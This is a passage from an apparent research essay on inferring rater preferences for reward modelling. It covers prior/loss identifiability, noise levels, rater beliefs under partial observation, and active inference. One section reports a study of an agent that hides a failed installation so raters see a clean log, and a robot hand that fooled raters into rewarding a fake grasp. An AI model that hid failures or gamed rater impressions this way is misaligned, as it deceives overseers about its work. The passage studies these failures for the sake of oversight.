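The test also assumes that help changes what raters see and not what they want. Suppose a third rater, Cleo, always sees both answers clearly but likes long answers more when she has help. The long answer is worth 0.5 to her without the tool and 2 with it, so she chooses it 24% of the time without the tool and 92% with it, exactly like Ana. Choices alone can't distinguish her from Ana, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. The assumption is easy to defend for a tool that checks facts but harder for extra time, because people who had to wait before judging whether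 someone had broken a rule relied more on the rule's wording.

### How many levels of noise?

Researchers who study perception and movement also have difficulty telling prior beliefs apart from loss functions. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) warned in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* that different combinations of the two can produce indistinguishable behaviour.

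A person who keeps stopping short of a target may expect targets to be close, or may dislike overshooting. Straub and colleagues found that their analysis of force production gave different priors under different cost functions. To examine the problem, they simulated someone for whom overshooting was about two and a half times as costly as undershooting. Their method could not determine how much of the shortfall came from each cause. Across 100 simulated datasets, it estimated the cost better when given the true prior, and the prior better when given the true cost.

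Varying the perceptual noise separates beliefs from preferences, because a prior belief has more influence when perception is poor. For example, two people might aim at a target 10 units away. One expects targets to be about 5 units away, with a variance of 4. The other has no expectations about distance but dislikes effort enough to stop 10% short.

| Person | Average distance, noise of 1 | Average distance, noise of 2 |
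|---|---|---|
| Expects close targets | 9 | 7.5 |
| Dislikes effort | 9 | 9 |

Straub and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a similar effort cost. They recovered both the prior and the cost from 45 attempts at each of two noise levels. With 90 attempts at a single level, the estimates were less certain and harder to separate.

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, proved much more general results in September 2026. They consider a person who perceives a quantity with noise, combines it with a prior and reports the estimate with the lowest expected loss. The loss is the size of the error raised to a power p, so a higher p punishes large errors more. If the noise is small and always the same, an observer with enough data can learn how finely the person perceives each value but can't separate the prior from the loss. Someone with prior₁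 and power p₁ behaves like someone with power p₂ and

prior₂ ∝ prior₁ · J^((p₂ − p₁)/4),

where J is the Fisher information, a measure that quadruples when perception becomes twice as fine. Suppose a person sees tilt twice as finely near vertical as elsewhere. If they expect all tilts equally and minimise squared error (p = 2), they will behave like someone with p = 4 who thinks near-vertical tilts are twice as likely as others.

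An observer with data from two noise levels can recover the prior, the loss and the perceptual precision for almost every model of this kind, even without knowing the size of either noise level. Hahn and colleagues checked this with existing data on how people judge tilt. With 2,000 trials at one viewing time, the log-likelihoods of the best- and worst-fitting loss functions usually differed by less than 5 units, too little to clearly favour either. When the same number of trials was split between two very different viewing times, the difference could exceed 20.

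The exceptions to the theorem are mathematically rare, but they include a popular model that Khaw and colleagues used to explain gambling. In this model, perception follows Weber's law and the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An experimenter can't separate the prior from the loss by varying only the noise, however many levels they use. They would also have to change people's expectations, for instance by showing them mostly very small and very large amounts. Straub's simulation used the same kind of perception and prior, but two noise levels were enough because the researchers had already assumed that the loss was squared error plus a penalty for effort.

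The requirements are stricter for raters. When people choose between two options that are both hard to perceive, the theory requires three noise levels, and preliminary simulations suggest that choices require more trials than numerical estimates do. The theory also assumes a one-dimensional quantity, small noise and a person who follows Bayes' rule. The quality of a chatbot answer has many dimensions, and the noise in judging it is probably large, so nobody knows whether the theorem's guarantees apply to rater data.

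Noise in the response itself can also make identification harder when data is limited. Hahn and colleagues prove that symmetric noise in a person's movements doesn't prevent identification if there is enough data. But in simulations for *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), more noise in people's actions made both the noise and the bias in their perception harder to recover. Even infinite data cannot separate two models if none of the experimenter's interventions makes them behave differently, as *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) points out.

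### Raters who see only part of the work

Some errors come from what the rater believes about events they never saw. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show the rater only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that fails to install some software and hides the error message. The rater sees a clean log and may conclude that nothing went wrong.

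They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace each reward with the average value of what the agent might have done, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is after seeing the log.

Suppose a failed installation is worth 2 units less than leaving the computer untouched. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent did nothing and a 10% chance of a hidden failure. The clean log seems 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 units better than a visible error, so at β = 1 the rater prefers it 86% of the time. An ordinary reward model, which receives the full record of what the agent did, would learn that hiding a failure is worth 1.8 units.

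Lang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever raters see only part of the work. If the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, the agent will make the rater overestimate its work more than the best behaviour would ("deceptive inflation"), sacrifice real value to make a better impression ("overjustification"), or both.

A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can correct for them, but not always completely. In the example, the preference for the clean log reveals only that

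0.9 · (value of doing nothing) + 0.1 · (value of a hidden failure) − (value of a visible failure) = 1.8.

One equation can't determine how the three values compare. If the developer also assumes that a failure is equally bad whether or not anyone sees it, the equation reduces to 0.9 · (nothing − failure) = 1.8, which gives the correct gap of 2. If the developer wrongly assumes that the rater is only 50% sure the agent did nothing, the gap comes out as 3.6, which is far too large, but a hidden failure still counts as a failure.

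In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) develop this extra assumption into a general theory. Listing a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events would be unrealistic, so they assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the installation failed". A rater's belief is then a list of how strongly the rater thinks each feature is present. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about different observations vary enough to reveal the value of every combination of features.

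The approach would help with a well-known failure from 2017, when an AI was being trained to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Raters watching a video sometimes rewarded it when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what those raters believed could credit the reward to grasping instead of to the hand's actual position. Finding out what raters believe is the hard part. Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from a large AI model's internal representations, but they have not tested this.

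### Goals and beliefs in a predictive mind

All these methods treat beliefs and preferences as separate. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, questioned this in a 2018 essay, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, because active inference treats a goal as a kind of prediction. He gives the example of a person whose model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering. They may bring failure about because they expect it, and an observer could conclude that they wanted to fail.

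We can put numbers on the example using the formula in which a person starts from default probabilities and adjusts them according to reward. Three people with β = 1 each choose a self-defeating option 70% of the time, for different reasons. The last column shows how often each person would choose it if the difference in reward were four times as large.

| What the person wants | Default probability of the self-defeating option | Chosen at normal stakes | Chosen at four times the stakes |
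|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, by 0.85 units | 50% | 70% | 97% |
| Neither | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Success, by 0.5 units | 79% | 70% | 34% |

Expectations and goals can therefore be separated here, but only if raising the stakes doesn't change the person's defaults. Kulveit argues that this isn't a safe assumption, because expectations and goals are too entangled in a predictive mind.

One commenter on the essay agreed that inferring people's values is hard but doubted that predictive processing adds any new difficulty. At least one version of active inference can reproduce expected-utility planning exactly, so choosing between the two frameworks would not change predictions of behaviour. The commenter also pointed out that expected-utility theory already has trouble separating beliefs from values, because different combinations of probabilities and utilities can represent the same preferences.

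Kulveit replied that his version does make a distinctive prediction, namely that people tend to act in ways that prove their beliefs right, even when this harms them. The commenter thought social life could explain this equally well, since people gain from appearing to have been right, and suggested testing animals that do not live in groups. An experimenter would make an animal believe it was further from its goal than it was, then correct the feedback. An animal that acts to confirm its predictions should first move back towards where it thought it was. The commenter admitted that such an experiment would have many confounds. They also objected that people seek out novelty more than the theory implies.

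Kulveit gave only a 60% probability that active inference is a basic mechanism of the mind, and 10% that the neuroscientist Karl Friston's explanation of goals is complete. His argument is best read as a warning about what could go wrong, because there is little direct evidence that people's goals work this way.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether predictive processing leaves room for desires. One objection is that if the brain only minimises surprise, a person should be happy to sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston and others replied in 2012 that people expect to eat, move and meet others, so a dark room would soon become very surprising. Colin Klein argued in 2018 that this reply doesn't solve the problem, because it either fails to match how real creatures behave or turns the theory into an idealisation that is not literally true of them.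 Another objection is that people act on predictions they think are probably false. For example, a hiker who sees a curved stick may step back even though it is very unlikely to be a snake. Expected utility explains this easily, since a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is worse than a certain loss of 1. A theory based only on prediction needs another explanation for why the unlikely prediction controls the action.

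Philosophers traditionally hold that a person should revise a belief that doesn't match the world, while an unmet desire gives them a reason to change the world. Active inference can express this difference between beliefs and desires through precision, because a person with a very precise prediction will act to make it come true instead of revising it.

A developer could use this difference to test raters. Some raters may favour answers with citations because they expect those answers to be more accurate, and others because they like citations. If the developer shows both groups good evidence that the citations were added at random, only the first group should stop favouring them. The test would fail with raters who hold their belief too firmly to revise it, since they would keep choosing as if they liked citations.
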